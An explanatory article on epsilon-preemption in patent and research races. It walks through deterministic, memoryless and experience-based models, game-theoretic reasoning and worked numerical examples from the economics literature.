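# Epsilon-preemption: when a small lead ends a research race

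## What is a research race, and what makes its outcome certain?

A research race is a contest in which firms spend money on research and the first to finish takes all or most of a prize. Economists who study these races usually have patents in mind. In some models, a firm that falls behind, even by an hour's work, gives up at once and leaves the other to finish alone. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, named this outcome epsilon-preemption, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, later drew on this line of work to look beyond patents at firms whose technology could end in disaster, with AI developers as their motivating case.

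### The prize, the costs and second place

In the simplest models, the prize is a single sum and the winner takes all of it. *Distributional Competition* (2026) uses a version in which each firm makes a breakthrough at some date, or never, and the first firm to make one wins the prize. Delay makes the prize worth less. At a discount rate *r*, a prize of 1 won at date *t* is worth e^(−*rt*) today, so at 5 percent a year, a prize of 100 won in ten years is worth about 61 now.

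In ordinary competition, a firm that cuts its production costs nearly as far as its rival does will normally earn something for the effort, but in a research race, a firm that reaches a patentable discovery a day after its rival may earn nothing. Vickers (1985), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Patent Races and Market Structure*, classifies such races as tournaments, which have winners and losers.

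In the famous case of the telephone, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for a patent on February 14, 1876, and Bell got it. *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) describes what happens to the loser today. The US patent office publishes an application no sooner than 18 months after its priority date, usually the day of filing, so a firm can keep funding its research for more than a year after it has lost. The examiner of the later application rejects the claims that the earlier one already covers. The winner then holds a legal monopoly over the contested idea, including the parts that the loser worked out independently.

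In practice, second place is usually worth something. Two firms rarely claim identical ideas, and the later filer can often keep a narrower patent on whatever the first did not cover. In their conference slides on the work, Thompson and Kuhn (2019) wrote that the winner takes all in theory but "takes more" in practice. Even so, Thompson told MIT Sloan that a losing firm is almost three times as likely to abandon its invention, and that a firm that persists has to find a technical route around the winner's patent. Some models include a payoff for the loser. In Doraszelski's (2003) *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, the loser collects a smaller sum from imitation when patent protection is imperfect.

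The winner and the loser of a research race both pay for their research. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) assume that each firm bears its accumulated costs however the race ends. Models differ in when firms pay. In Loury's (1979) *Market Structure and Innovation*, a firm pays everything at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulate Loury's model in a paper also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, adding a running cost that lasts until some firm succeeds. The timing matters for any theory of quitting because a firm cannot recover what it has already spent, so only future costs can give it a reason to leave.

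Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a firm that stays to the end spends 60. A firm alone makes 40. If two evenly matched firms both stay to the end, each has half a chance at the prize, worth 50, and expects to lose 10. This race has room for only one profitable firm, so each would like the other to leave. If the prize is 150 instead, two evenly matched firms expect to make 15 each. A slight lead then gives neither firm a reason to leave, as long as luck keeps their chances close to even.

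### Three ways research can turn into discovery

Whether a firm can be ahead depends on how research produces results. Suppose firms A and B spend at the same rate, but A has worked on a problem for 24 months and B for 23.

In a deterministic race, a given amount of research is certain to produce the invention. Suppose it takes 36 months of work, and firm A has 12 months left while firm B has 13. A is the leader, the firm with less research left to do, and B is the follower. If both carry on at the same pace, A is certain to win and B gains nothing from what it spends over the next 12 months. B can win only by working faster than A for long enough to pass it. Kassab and Xie use a race of this type, in which firms build up knowledge and the first to reach a fixed level wins the prize. Vickers points out that neither firm in such a race knows what the other will do. These models remove only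 technological uncertainty, which a firm would face even if it had no rivals.

In a memoryless race, discovery depends on luck, and past work does not improve the odds. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces the patent-race literature to memoryless models by Loury in 1979 and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz in 1980. Lee and Wilde's model is also memoryless. Each firm has a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery, given that it has not yet done so. This rate depends only on what the firm spends. Research is then like rolling a die until a six comes up, where twenty failures don't make a six more likely on the next roll. Vickers shows this by letting e^(−*z*) be the probability that *z* units of research fail to produce the discovery. A firm that has already done *u* units without success will fail through the next *z* units with probability e^(−(*u*+*z*)) / e^(−*u*)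 = e^(−*z*), the same as for a firm that starts today.

So A's extra month is worth nothing, and a memoryless race has no leader. The payoffs confirm it. In Lee and Wilde's model, as Vickers sets it out, a firm with hazard rate *x*₁ facing a rival with hazard rate *x*₂ expects a profit of

(*x*₁*V* − *c*) / (*r* + *x*₁ + *x*₂) − *f*

where *V* is the prize, *c* the running cost, *r* the discount rate and *f* the cost of starting. No term in it measures how long either firm has been at work. A firm can still be the favourite, by spending more. With hazard rates of 0.2 and 0.1 a year, the bigger spender wins two times in three, after an average wait of three years and four months. But that edge comes from current spending, and the rival can erase it tomorrow by spending as much. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that such a contest is not a race at all, because no firm can ever pull ahead.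 The question of preemption cannot arise in it.

Between certainty and pure luck lies research in which the chance of discovery grows with experience, the stock of past research that determines how close a firm is to discovery. Say that each month of work adds 0.2 percentage points to a firm's monthly chance. A then has a 4.8 percent chance of success in the coming month and B has 4.6 percent. A leads, and B may win anyway. Doraszelski writes a firm's hazard rate as

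*h* = λ*u* + γ*z*^ψ

with *u* for current effort, *z* for experience, λ and γ for how much each of them counts, and ψ for how steeply the value of experience rises. Setting γ to zero gives back the memoryless case. Past work can count because researchers build on intermediate results, or simply because experiments take time. A laboratory that grows bacterial cultures may owe this month's discovery to a culture it started last spring. Experience can also drain away, as when staff leave, and Doraszelski's model allows for that too.

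When luck and experience both matter, a follower can win in two ways. B might get lucky and make the discovery next month, on its 4.6 percent chance, while still having less experience than A. Or B might first build up more experience than A and become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues use the word "leapfrogging" only for this overtaking in experience. In their models, a follower stays in the race more because it hopes to overtake the leader than because it hopes for a lucky win.

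### How the models predict what rivals will do

In the earliest models, each firm chose its spending once, at the start. Fudenberg and Koh contrast these with later models, in which firms watch their rivals' progress and respond to it. A firm in such a race has to consider what its rival will do next, and what the rival expects it to do after that. Economists analyze these decisions with a few tools from game theory.

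Backward induction means working out the last decision first and then reasoning back to the present. For example, suppose two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. With one or two matches left, the player to move can take them all and win. With three left, the player to move loses, because either choice leaves the opponent one or two. So with four left, the player to move should take one, leaving three. Players who reason this way know who will win before the first move.

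This reasoning also exposes bluffs. Suppose an established firm warns a newcomer that it will double its research budget if the newcomer enters the field. If the newcomer enters, each firm would lose 10 if the established firm doubled its budget, but make 5 if it carried on as before. If the newcomer stays out, it makes nothing and the established firm makes 40. A newcomer that believes the warning stays out, so the established firm never has to act on it. Neither firm could then do better by changing its own plan alone, so their plans form a Nash equilibrium. Yet the threat is empty, because once the newcomer has entered, the established firm would rather make 5 than lose 10. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each firm's plan is best for it at every point of the race, so no empty threat is believed. Fudenberg and colleagues credit this idea to Reinhard Selten's 1965 work. In this example,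 the newcomer enters and the established firm carries on as before.

The requirement matters a great deal when only one firm can profitably stay in the race. Without it, a firm that was behind could vow to continue whatever happened, and the leader, facing a loss if both stayed, would quit. Fudenberg and colleagues note that followers could then preempt leaders. Vickers makes the same point about credibility with a running race in which running hurts more the faster one goes. A runner who starts some way back may not bother to compete because he believes the runner in front would respond to any burst of speed he could reasonably make.

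Sometimes no pair of definite choices is stable. Suppose a leader can work slowly or fast, and a follower just behind can quit or sprint. If the leader is sure to go slowly, the follower sprints to catch up, so the leader does better to go fast. The follower then does better to quit, which lets the leader slow down and makes sprinting worthwhile again. The stable outcome is for each to use a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose sprinting costs the follower 10 and earns it 40 if the leader is slow, but nothing if the leader is fast. The follower is then indifferent between sprinting and quitting when the leader goes slowly one time in four. If going fast costs the leader an extra 6 and being caught costs it 30, the leader is indifferent when the follower sprints one time in five. With these probabilities, neither can gain by changing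 its strategy.

### A slight lead and the opposite extreme

Suppose a race has room for only one firm, each firm sees the other's progress as it happens, and a follower cannot overtake a leader who keeps working. Then in subgame-perfect equilibrium, even the smallest lead makes the follower drop out at once, and the leader continues as a monopolist.

Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) named epsilon-preemption and gave a more general account of its conditions. They noted that the result had already appeared in deterministic models by Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) and by Gilbert and Newbery (1982). Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar conclusion for two players competing for an indivisible prize, finding that the winner often behaves exactly as if the rival did not exist. In their model, how much each player values the prize,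 how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress also help to decide who wins, so distance from the finishing line is only part of what counts as a lead.

In memoryless models, by contrast, firms compete hard until the day of discovery. Fudenberg and colleagues called both outcomes "extreme cases" and attributed them to very special assumptions about what firms know and how research works. In one of their three models, a slight lead can be decisive even when discovery depends on luck. In the other two, where research passes through stages or news of a rival's progress arrives late, firms that are nearly level can keep competing, but one that falls far enough behind gives up.

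## Why does a slight lead end a race whose outcome is certain?

In a deterministic race, spending more brings the invention sooner, so a firm that is sure to outspend its rival is sure to win. Economists first modeled these races as auctions in which each firm bids once. In later models, firms take turns and respond to each other, which explains more clearly why a follower gives up.

### One bid each

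In the model of Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), a firm's bid is its total research spending. The highest bidder invents first and gets the patent, and every firm loses what it bid. Vickers explains why no pair of definite bids is stable. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 10. A firm that bids less than its rival would do better to bid nothing. If both bid the same amount, each would rather add a penny and win outright. If only one bids, it will want to cut its bid to almost nothing, which the other could easily beat.

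Dasgupta and Stiglitz avoided this problem by letting a firm that is already active bid first. It bids the full 10, and no other firm can gain by bidding more. Only one firm does any research, but it makes no profit because it had to spend the whole value of the prize to keep the others out.

Gilbert and Newbery (1982) considered a monopolist and a newcomer who needs a patent to enter the market. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 if it keeps the market to itself, and each firm earns 35 if the newcomer gets in. The newcomer will then pay up to 35 for the patent, and the monopolist will pay up to 65, the amount it would lose if the newcomer won. In Gilbert and Newbery's auction only the winner pays, and the monopolist wins with a bid of 35. Two competing firms usually earn less between them than one monopolist would, so the monopolist usually values the patent more, and even a small difference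 in value decides the auction.

Critics soon found conditions under which the monopolist would lose. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument assumes nobody can sell the patent afterwards. If the newcomer could sell the patent to the monopolist, the newcomer could hope for more than 35. Salant concluded that a newcomer who is better at research would then always win. Vickers adds that the monopolist may have to win several patents to keep the newcomer out. If either of two patents would let the newcomer in, the monopolist must pay 35 for each, or 70 in total, which is more than the 65 it is trying to protect.

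A more basic problem is that real research spending is gone whether or not the firm wins. Once losers pay too, the outcome depends on who bids first. If the monopolist bids first, it has to bid 35. If the newcomer bids first, it expects to be outbid and so bids nothing, and the monopolist gets the patent for next to nothing. Rewarding the firm that moves second is awkward in a model of a race. Vickers traces the problem to the single bid, which commits each firm to all its spending at the start, with no chance to react.

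### A race in steps

Harris and Vickers replaced the single bid with a series of moves. The firms take turns, and each sees how far the other has come before deciding how much to spend. Osborne (2004) gives a simplified version in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, where firms advance by whole steps. The example here keeps his rules but changes the numbers.

Firms A and B compete for a prize of 10. On its turn, a firm can stay where it is for nothing, advance one step for 1, or advance two steps for 3, so hurrying costs more per step. Both firms are four steps from the invention, and A moves first. With no rival, A would take four single steps, spend 4 and make a profit of 6.

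Backward induction starts near the finish, when both firms are one or two steps away. The firm whose turn it is should finish at once, even if that costs 3, because otherwise the other firm will finish on its turn.

Now suppose A is two steps away and B is three or more. B can't finish on its next turn, however much it spends. A can wait to see what B does and still finish first. So B does best to spend nothing, and A can take its last two steps one at a time.

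At the start, each firm wants to be the first to get within two steps of the end. If A took a single step, it would be three steps away, and B could pay 3 to move from four steps away to two. A would then have no hope of winning. So A pays 3 to move to two steps away first. B quits, and A finishes with two single steps. A has spent a total of 5 and makes a profit of 5.

Suppose B keeps racing anyway. If it pays 3 to draw level with A at two steps from the finish, A pays another 3 and finishes at once. B has lost 3, while A still makes 4. If B instead pays 1 to move to three steps from the finish, A takes a single step and needs one more. B has lost 1, and if it then pays 3 for a sprint, its loss rises to 4, because A finishes on the next turn.

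A's threat to speed up is credible because, at that point, A pays 3 more to win 10. The threat would be credible even if A regretted entering the race. In Osborne's version, the prize is worth between 6 and 7 and a double step costs 4. If the rival chases, the leader pays 4 twice and loses money overall. The leader should still pay the second 4, because the first is already spent and the prize is worth more than 4.

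B's presence changes only A's first move. A hurries once, which costs 1 more than taking two single steps, and from then on behaves as if B did not exist.

The same reasoning works further from the finish, in bands two steps wide. This table shows who wins from each pair of positions:

| | B is 1–2 steps away | B is 3–4 steps away | B is 5–6 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A is 1–2 steps away** | whoever moves first | A | A |
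| **A is 3–4 steps away** | B | whoever moves first | A |
| **A is 5–6 steps away** | B | B | whoever moves first |

A one-step lead is enough to end the race if it puts the leader in a nearer band, as when A is four steps from the finish and B is five. But if A is three steps away and B is four, B can still win if it moves next. This example does not quite produce epsilon-preemption because its steps are large.

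### From large steps to the smallest lead

In the full model, which Vickers sets out in his thesis, a firm can advance any distance. If it spends *a* on its turn, it moves *w*(*a*) closer to the finishing line, where *w* increases with *a*. Each firm has its own value for the prize and its own discount rate, and no firm recovers what it spends.

The solution depends on a series of critical distances for each firm. The first, *C*₁, is the furthest a firm can be from the finish line and still reach it in one move without paying more than the prize is worth. The second, *C*₂, is the furthest it can be and still avoid losing money overall if it gets within *C*₁ in one move and then finishes at whatever pace it likes. Each later distance is defined from the one before it in the same way. In the step example, the first four distances for both firms are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the outer edges of the bands.

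If A is within its *n*th distance and B is beyond its own *n*th distance, for some *n*, A wins no matter whose turn it is, and B never spends anything. Vickers calls this A's safety zone. If both firms lie between the same two consecutive distances, they are in a trigger zone. The firm whose turn it is moves into its safety zone, and the other gives up. If both are too far away for the prize to cover the cost of reaching it, neither starts.

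The proof works outward from the finishing line. In the innermost trigger zone, the firm with the turn finishes immediately. A firm just outside that zone would waste money by entering it, because its rival would have the next turn and win, so the rival is safe. The same argument then settles the next band out. *On Games of Perfect Information* (Carmona 2003) later used this race as a test case for a general method and proved that the race has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though payoffs jump at the finishing line.

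If the firms can revise their spending every month or every day instead of every year, each can cover less ground in a turn, so the trigger zones get narrower. As the time between revisions approaches zero, the zones shrink to a line, provided that a firm cannot buy a large advance in a very short time by spending a great deal at once. For two identical firms, both are equally far from the invention on this line. If either firm is even slightly closer, it is in its safety zone and its rival drops out, which is epsilon-preemption.

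A bigger prize does not keep the follower in the race, because the follower has no chance of winning and its expected winnings are zero whatever the prize. A bigger prize also makes the leader willing to spend more to defend its lead. If luck kept the two firms' chances close to even, a large enough prize could make it worthwhile for both to stay.

### Who is really ahead

When the firms differ, the firm with less research left may have to quit. Suppose that in the step example the prize is worth 10 to A but only 4.5 to B, and both are four steps away. Even if B moves first, it can't win profitably. Getting within two steps of the finish would cost B 3 and finishing would cost another 2, which is more than 4.5. If B took one step instead, A would pay 3 to get within two steps and B would have to give up. So B stays out, and A takes four single steps, as it would without a rival. If A moved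 first, it could even start from five steps away and still beat B.

Vickers finds a simple formula for one case with very short turns. Suppose a firm's speed is its rate of spending raised to a power *η* between 0 and 1, so that each extra unit of money buys less progress than the last. If the two firms discount the future equally, the line that divides their safety zones is

*Y* = (*V*_B / *V*_A)^*η* × *X*

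where *X* and *Y* are the distances of A and B from the invention, and *V*_A and *V*_B are what the prize is worth to each. A wins if B is further away than this line. Say *η* is one half and the prize is worth four times as much to A. The line is then *Y* = *X*/2, so A with 100 units of research left drives out B with 51.

Efficiency and patience also help a firm win. If A makes twice as much progress as its rival for the same money and the firms are otherwise identical, A can again be nearly twice as far from the invention and still win. Patience helps because a firm that discounts heavily puts little value on a prize still years away, so it will spend less to defend a position far from the finish.

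Vickers gives reasons why an established firm may have several of these advantages. It may already have a sales network, while a newcomer would have to pay for one out of the prize. It may have more research experience and be better at research. It may also be able to borrow more cheaply, which lowers its discount rate.

An established firm may care only about stopping the newcomer. Vickers and Harris analyzed this case separately, leaving out discounting to keep the analysis tractable. The defender only has to get close enough to the finishing line that the newcomer would lose any contest, so it can defend positions that it would not defend if it had to pay to finish. It can win even if it is further from the invention than the newcomer, is worse at research, and values stopping the newcomer less than the newcomer values winning. Once the defender is safe, both firms stop work, and an invention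 that the newcomer could have developed profitably on its own may never appear.

### What happens at an exact tie

In the model with turns, the first mover wins a tie between identical firms. The order of moves is arbitrary, but it matters less as turns get shorter. When turns are very short, it matters only if the firms are exactly level. Otherwise, the smallest difference in position, prize value or efficiency settles the race.

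If tied firms have to move at the same time, both may spend heavily. In the single-bid model, the stable outcome for two firms is a mixed strategy in which each bids a random amount between 0 and the value of the prize, with all amounts equally likely. If the prize is 10, a firm that bids 6 wins six times in ten, so it expects to collect 6, the same amount it pays. This holds for every other bid too, so neither firm expects a profit. Each spends 5 on average, so their combined spending averages the full value of the prize.

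Fudenberg and colleagues studied a race in which firms advance in steps and move simultaneously. With the costs from the earlier example, if both firms are two steps from the end, each pays 3 to finish immediately, because a slower firm would certainly lose. If a coin toss decides who gets the patent when both finish together, each expects 5 − 3 = 2. A lone firm in the same position would have made 8. Further from the end, tied firms may choose their speed at random until one gets ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a burst of research that uses up the monopoly profit on average, after which one firm becomes a monopolist.

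A small difference between the firms has a large effect on total spending. If they are exactly level and move at the same time, they can spend as much as the prize is worth, but if one is slightly ahead and both know it, the follower spends nothing and the leader has no reason to hurry.

### What an outsider would see

Because the follower quits at once, the race involves no duplicated spending. In the step example, A spends 5 and B spends nothing. If B had sprinted after A's first move, A would have spent 6 and B 3, for a total of 9, and the invention would have arrived one of A's turns sooner. Society gains from the follower's exit only if that earlier date is worth less than the extra 4.

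The leader then works at the pace of a firm with no rival. In the example, doubling the prize to 20 would not make A faster, because A doesn't discount the future and single steps are still the cheapest way to finish. A firm that did discount would speed up for a bigger prize, with or without a rival.

Only one firm is active both here and in Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model. Their firm spends the whole prize to keep others out and makes no profit, while A makes 5 out of a possible 6. The difference comes from when each has to spend. Their firm has only one bid, so it must spend enough at the start to deter everyone. A can hold money back and spend it only if B tries to catch up. If the threat of that spending deters B, A doesn't have to spend the money and can keep most of its profit.

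This makes the number of active firms a poor guide to potential competition. A field with one active firm may have had a second contender that was almost as close to the invention. But that rival may do little to discipline the firm that remains. Harris and Vickers suggested that in patent races, the potential competition faced by an established monopolist may matter little or not at all.

### What the argument needs

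A slight lead ends the race only if the firms can see each other's moves. A takes its last two steps slowly because it would notice a sprint by B in time to respond. If B could catch up unseen, A could not count on B to quit.

The firms also need to know each other's costs and how much each values the prize. Osborne suggests that uncertainty about a rival's costs could keep both firms in the race. A firm that thinks its rival may be inefficient has some hope of winning, and may keep working until the rival's behaviour convinces it otherwise. Vickers wanted to add such uncertainty to the model but judged it too difficult with the game theory of the time.

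The argument assumes that neither firm can bind itself in advance. In Osborne's example, the prize is 6.5, a single step costs 1, a double step costs 4, and both firms start four steps away. Without commitments, the first mover pays 4 to get within two steps, its rival quits, and it finishes with a profit of 0.5. If the rival has signed a contract that forces it to answer every advance with a double step, the first mover could still win by taking two double steps, but these would cost 8, more than the prize, so it does better to stay out. The rival then finishes with four single steps, makes 2.5, and never has to carry out the contract. Prepaid research can have a similar effect. A follower that has already paid for its remaining work saves nothing by quitting, so the leader's threat no longer gives it a reason to leave.

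Finally, the leader has to be able to pay for its threat. In the original example, A plans to spend 5, but it would need 6 to answer a chase. Suppose A has exactly 5 and B has at least 6. A pays 3 to get within two steps and has 2 left. B pays 3 to draw level. A cannot afford the double step that would finish the race, and if it takes a single step, B pays another 3 and wins. A foresees this and stays out, so it loses the race because it lacks 1 more, even though it would not have had to spend it. Osborne notes more generally that a debt limit can change the outcome even when it is higher than the debt the winner would have run up.

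The outcome also depends on how the two budgets compare. If A and B each have only 5, A wins again, because after B has paid 3 to draw level, neither firm can afford another double step and A has the next turn. But if B has 6, raising A's value for the prize to 20 would not help A, because A is held back by a lack of cash.

Leininger's *Patent Competition, Rent Dissipation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (working paper 1988, journal article 1991) models a patent race between an established firm and an entrant, with budgets as a central part. It builds on the dollar auction, a game in which players keep raising their bids and the loser has to pay too. Each investment reduces what a firm has left, and so changes which threats it can still carry out. Leininger found that budgets help determine who wins and how much of the profit the firms spend on the contest. The entrant can win and make money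 even though the patent is worth less to it than to the established firm. Leininger therefore considered firms' access to loans important to how a patent system works. In the example above, a loan of 1 would be enough for A to win the race, and A would never need to spend it.

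## Does a slight lead still deter when discovery depends on luck?

The first of the three models by Fudenberg and colleagues shows that a slight lead can still be decisive when discovery depends on luck. In a deterministic race, the follower gives up because it is certain to lose. When luck matters, a firm that is slightly behind may have an almost even chance of making the discovery first. But both firms would expect to lose money if both stayed, and the follower gives up because it knows that the leader will not leave.

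### Experience improves the odds

In this model, two firms compete for a prize *V*. At any moment, each firm either does research, at a cost of *c* a year, or does none. It can't go faster by spending more, so its experience is the time it has spent on research. A firm's hazard rate, *μ*, depends only on its experience and rises with it. Firm A starts first and firm B a little later, and each knows how long the other has been doing research. As long as A keeps going, B can never have more experience than A, though it can still make the discovery first by luck.

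In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, a firm that stops cannot rejoin the race. They think this rule barely reduces the model's realism, since a firm that pauses only falls further behind. They need the rule because their race has no final date, and without it firms could sustain many other outcomes by threatening actions much later in the race.

In a short interval d*t*, a firm has a chance *μ* d*t* of winning *V* and pays *c* d*t*, so it expects to gain (*μV* − *c*) d*t*. It is still racing at that point only if neither firm has already made the discovery. Firm *i*'s expected profit is therefore

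*Π*ᵢ = ∫ e^(−*rt*) *S*(*t*) [*μ*ᵢ(*t*)*V* − *c*] d*t*

where the integral runs from the firm's starting date onward, *r* is the discount rate, and *S*(*t*) is the probability that neither firm has succeeded by date *t*.

### Room for only one

The result needs a race that pays for one firm but not for two. Let *M*(*t*) be a single firm's hazard rate added up over its first *t* years of work, so that e^(−*M*(*t*)) is the chance that it has found nothing by then. A firm alone makes a profit if

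∫ e^(−*rt* − *M*(*t*)) [*μ*(*t*)*V* − *c*] d*t* > 0

and two firms that start together and both stay to the end each make a loss if

∫ e^(−*rt* − 2*M*(*t*)) [*μ*(*t*)*V* − *c*] d*t* < 0

The two formulas differ only by the 2 in front of *M*(*t*). A rival makes it more likely that the race will end before a given month, but doesn't raise the firm's costs or lower its chance of success in that month if the race gets that far. An early end hurts because research here is an investment. At first the hazard rate is too low for the expected winnings to cover the cost, so the firm relies on later, profitable months that it may never reach.

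With a constant hazard rate, *μV* − *c* would have the same sign throughout the race. Any race that was profitable for one firm would also be profitable for two, unless there was a cost of starting. So in this model, experience both allows one firm to be ahead and creates the early losses that can make the race profitable for only one.

If both inequalities hold and A starts before B by any margin, the race has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium (Proposition 1 of the 1983 paper). In that equilibrium, A does research until it makes the discovery and B drops out at once.

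### A week's head start

Take a prize of 100 and research that costs 30 a year, and ignore discounting. A firm can't make the discovery in its first year of work. After that, its hazard rate is 0.5 a year. (The published proof assumes a hazard rate that rises without jumps, but Fudenberg and colleagues note that a longer proof could do without this.)

A lone firm spends 30 in its first year. It then expects to gain 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 a year for two years on average, or 40 in total, so its expected profit is 10. If two firms start together, their combined hazard rate after the first year is 1, so the race lasts only one more year on average. Each firm spends 30 and then expects to gain 20, an expected loss of 10, so the race is profitable only for a firm racing alone. Discounting at 5 percent a year would lower the lone firm's profit to about 5 and raise each rival's loss to about 11.

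Now suppose A starts 0.02 years, or about a week, before B. If both stayed to the end, A would have a 1 percent chance of making the discovery before B started. After that their chances would be equal, so B would win 49.5 percent of the time overall. Their expected losses would also be close, at 9.8 for A and 10.2 for B.

These losses include the cost of the first year, which the firms gradually pay off. Eventually, each has so little of it left to pay that it is willing to race to the end even if its rival does too. If both stay, A expects to gain 20.2 after completing its first year. It can afford to stay once the rest of that year will cost less than 20.2, which happens after 0.327 years. B has to pay for an extra week, during which A might win, so it can afford to stay only once A has been at work for 0.360 years.

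Counting from A's start, A passes its point of no return on day 119, and B would pass its own on day 131. Between those dates, A is sure to stay and B would lose money by continuing. On day 119, B expects to lose about 1 more if it continues to the end than if it leaves immediately, so it leaves by day 119.

On day 118, A would still lose money in a race to the end. But A knows that B will leave tomorrow, so A stays. B knows this too, so it leaves on day 118 to save a day's costs. The same reasoning applies on every earlier day, so B never starts.

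If B started anyway and held on until day 119, it would spend 9.2 for nothing. Neither firm can make the discovery during its first year, so A would lose nothing and B couldn't wear it down.

A shorter lead shortens the critical period but doesn't remove it. If A starts one day before B, there are still about 40 hours in which A can profitably stay in the race but B can't. If they start at the same moment, both pass the point of no return after four months, and neither has more reason to leave than the other.

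### Why the leader never quits

Fudenberg and colleagues prove the general result with a break-even curve. For each level of a rival's experience, the curve gives the experience a firm needs to break even from that moment on if both race to the end. In the example, a firm needs 0.254 years of experience against a rival that is just starting, 0.333 years against one that is level with it, and 0.425 years against one that has worked for a year or more. The required experience rises with the rival's, but more slowly.

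On a graph with A's experience along one axis and B's along the other, the race follows a diagonal line while both are working, because each gains a day of experience every day. A's head start shifts this line to A's side of the graph, where it reaches A's break-even curve before it reaches B's.

To show that no other equilibrium exists, suppose that A might sometimes quit. There must be a last date at which it could quit, because a firm with enough experience will stay whatever its rival does. After that date A never quits, so B must either quit at once or race to the end. B would gain nothing by working for a while and quitting later, because the early months bring only losses.

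Suppose A, which has more experience than B, might quit around some date. B would race to the end only if it had enough experience to break even. But A would then expect a profit and would not consider quitting, so B must leave on that date. Just before that date, A knows it will soon be alone in a profitable race, so it would not quit then either, which contradicts the assumption. A therefore never quits, and B never starts because it would lose money against a rival that never quits.

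The same curve limits what a lead can do. In the example, a firm that has done just over five months of research will carry on however far ahead its rival is. Suppose A and B each began without knowing about the other and found out only after both had worked for at least six months. Neither would leave, even though both would have expected a loss had they known at the start. Once both have completed their first year, their hazard rates are equal and the race becomes memoryless. So in this model, a small lead can keep a rival from starting or make it leave early on, but it can't drive out one that has already done most of the unprofitable work. In a deterministic race, a follower may have to quit even near the end.

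### A bigger prize

If the prize rises to 150 and everything else stays the same, a lone firm expects to make 60. Two firms that start together expect to make 15 each, so both can enter profitably. If A has a week's head start, B still expects to make 14.6, so it starts work.

No head start would keep B out as long as A has not yet made the discovery. Even if A has been at work for more than a year, B can expect to make 3.7 by starting from nothing, because a 30 percent chance of winning is worth the cost.

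With research at 30 a year, the outcome depends on the prize as follows:

| Prize | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 90 | Research loses money even for one firm |
| 90 to 120 | The smallest lead keeps the follower out |
| 120 to 138 | The follower competes if it is close, but a long lead keeps it out |
| Above 138 | No lead keeps the follower out |

At a prize of 130, for example, B stays out only if A leads by at least four and a half months. The lead needed to keep B out depends on the prize relative to the cost. If research cost 60 a year, every figure in the table would double.

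When discovery depends on luck, a follower with a 49.5 percent chance of winning will stay in the race if the prize is large enough to justify the cost. In a deterministic race, the follower drops out however large the prize is.

Some general statements of the result omit the requirement that two competing firms would lose money. In their introduction, Fudenberg and colleagues write that a follower must have some hope of becoming the favourite to remain active. With a prize of 150, B has no such hope and competes anyway. The background paper for Tirole's 2014 Nobel Prize in economics says that the follower will stay out if firms observe each other's past spending perfectly and there are no intermediate discoveries. Both conditions hold in the same example, but B does not stay out. The formal proposition includes the requirement, so the example does not contradict it.

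The 1983 model has only two firms, but extending its arithmetic to more suggests that a small lead might limit the number of competitors without creating a monopoly. At a prize of 140, two equal firms expect to make 10 each, while three would lose about 3 each. A third firm that started slightly later than the others should therefore stay out, and the first two would race to the end.

### When firms can choose how hard to work

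The prize of 150 can support two firms partly because neither can speed up. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that if firms could vary their effort, rivalry might raise their costs until the prize could support only one. They mention this briefly in their conclusion and don't work it out for this model, but a small change to the example shows how it could happen.

Suppose that after its first year, a firm can quadruple its hazard rate to 2 a year by spending 184 a year instead of 30. A lone firm would not do this. At the slow pace, it expects to gain 90 from the end of its first year, and at the fast pace only 58. With two firms, the expected gains from that point are:

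| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm goes slowly** | 45 | 18 |
| **Firm goes fast** | 46.4 | 29 |

Each firm does better by going fast, whatever the other does, so both go fast. Since each spends 30 on its first year and expects to gain 29 afterward, two equal firms now expect to lose 1 each. The prize is still 150, but competition has eliminated the profit that made the race worthwhile for a second firm.

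A week's head start is again decisive. If both stayed, B would expect to lose about 2, while A would still make a very small profit. A is sure to stay, so B never starts. Without a rival, A goes slowly and expects to make 60.

Variable effort can restore epsilon-preemption at a larger prize, but whether it does depends on the cost of going fast. If going fast cost 160 a year instead of 184, both firms would still hurry, but each would expect to make 5 overall, so both could profitably compete.

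Doraszelski studied a race with both luck and variable effort and found a very different pattern. The model has no exact solution, so he computed the firms' best strategies numerically. In most of his cases, the follower spends more than the leader to try to catch up. The leader can ease off because its past work already gives it a good chance of success. The exception is when the value of experience rises steeply. The follower then spends less than the leader early on, but more once it has built up enough experience.

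The difference comes largely from the cost of staying in the race. In the 1983 model, a firm has to pay the full running cost or leave. In Doraszelski's model, the cost is half the square of a firm's effort, so a small effort costs almost nothing. A firm can even stop spending and still have some chance of a discovery from its past work. Staying in the race therefore never forces a firm to lose money, so both firms can always stay in.

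Only the third model in the 1983 paper is deterministic, although Doraszelski lists the paper among deterministic models. In its first model, discovery depends on luck as much as it does in Doraszelski's own. A follower is more likely to quit if it must run a large laboratory to have any chance of discovery than if it can keep a few researchers on the problem at little cost.

### What the leader has to be able to do

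A slight lead can therefore be decisive even when discovery is uncertain. When there is room for only one, the leader must be able to make sure of staying ahead, but it doesn't need to be sure of winning. In the example with a prize of 100, B would win almost half the time if both stayed, but A would always reach the point of no return first.

A only has to keep working to stay ahead in this model, because B can't work any faster. Fudenberg and colleagues argue that this fixed pace is not essential. If firms can speed up but see each other's progress immediately, the leader can respond to a faster follower before it catches up.

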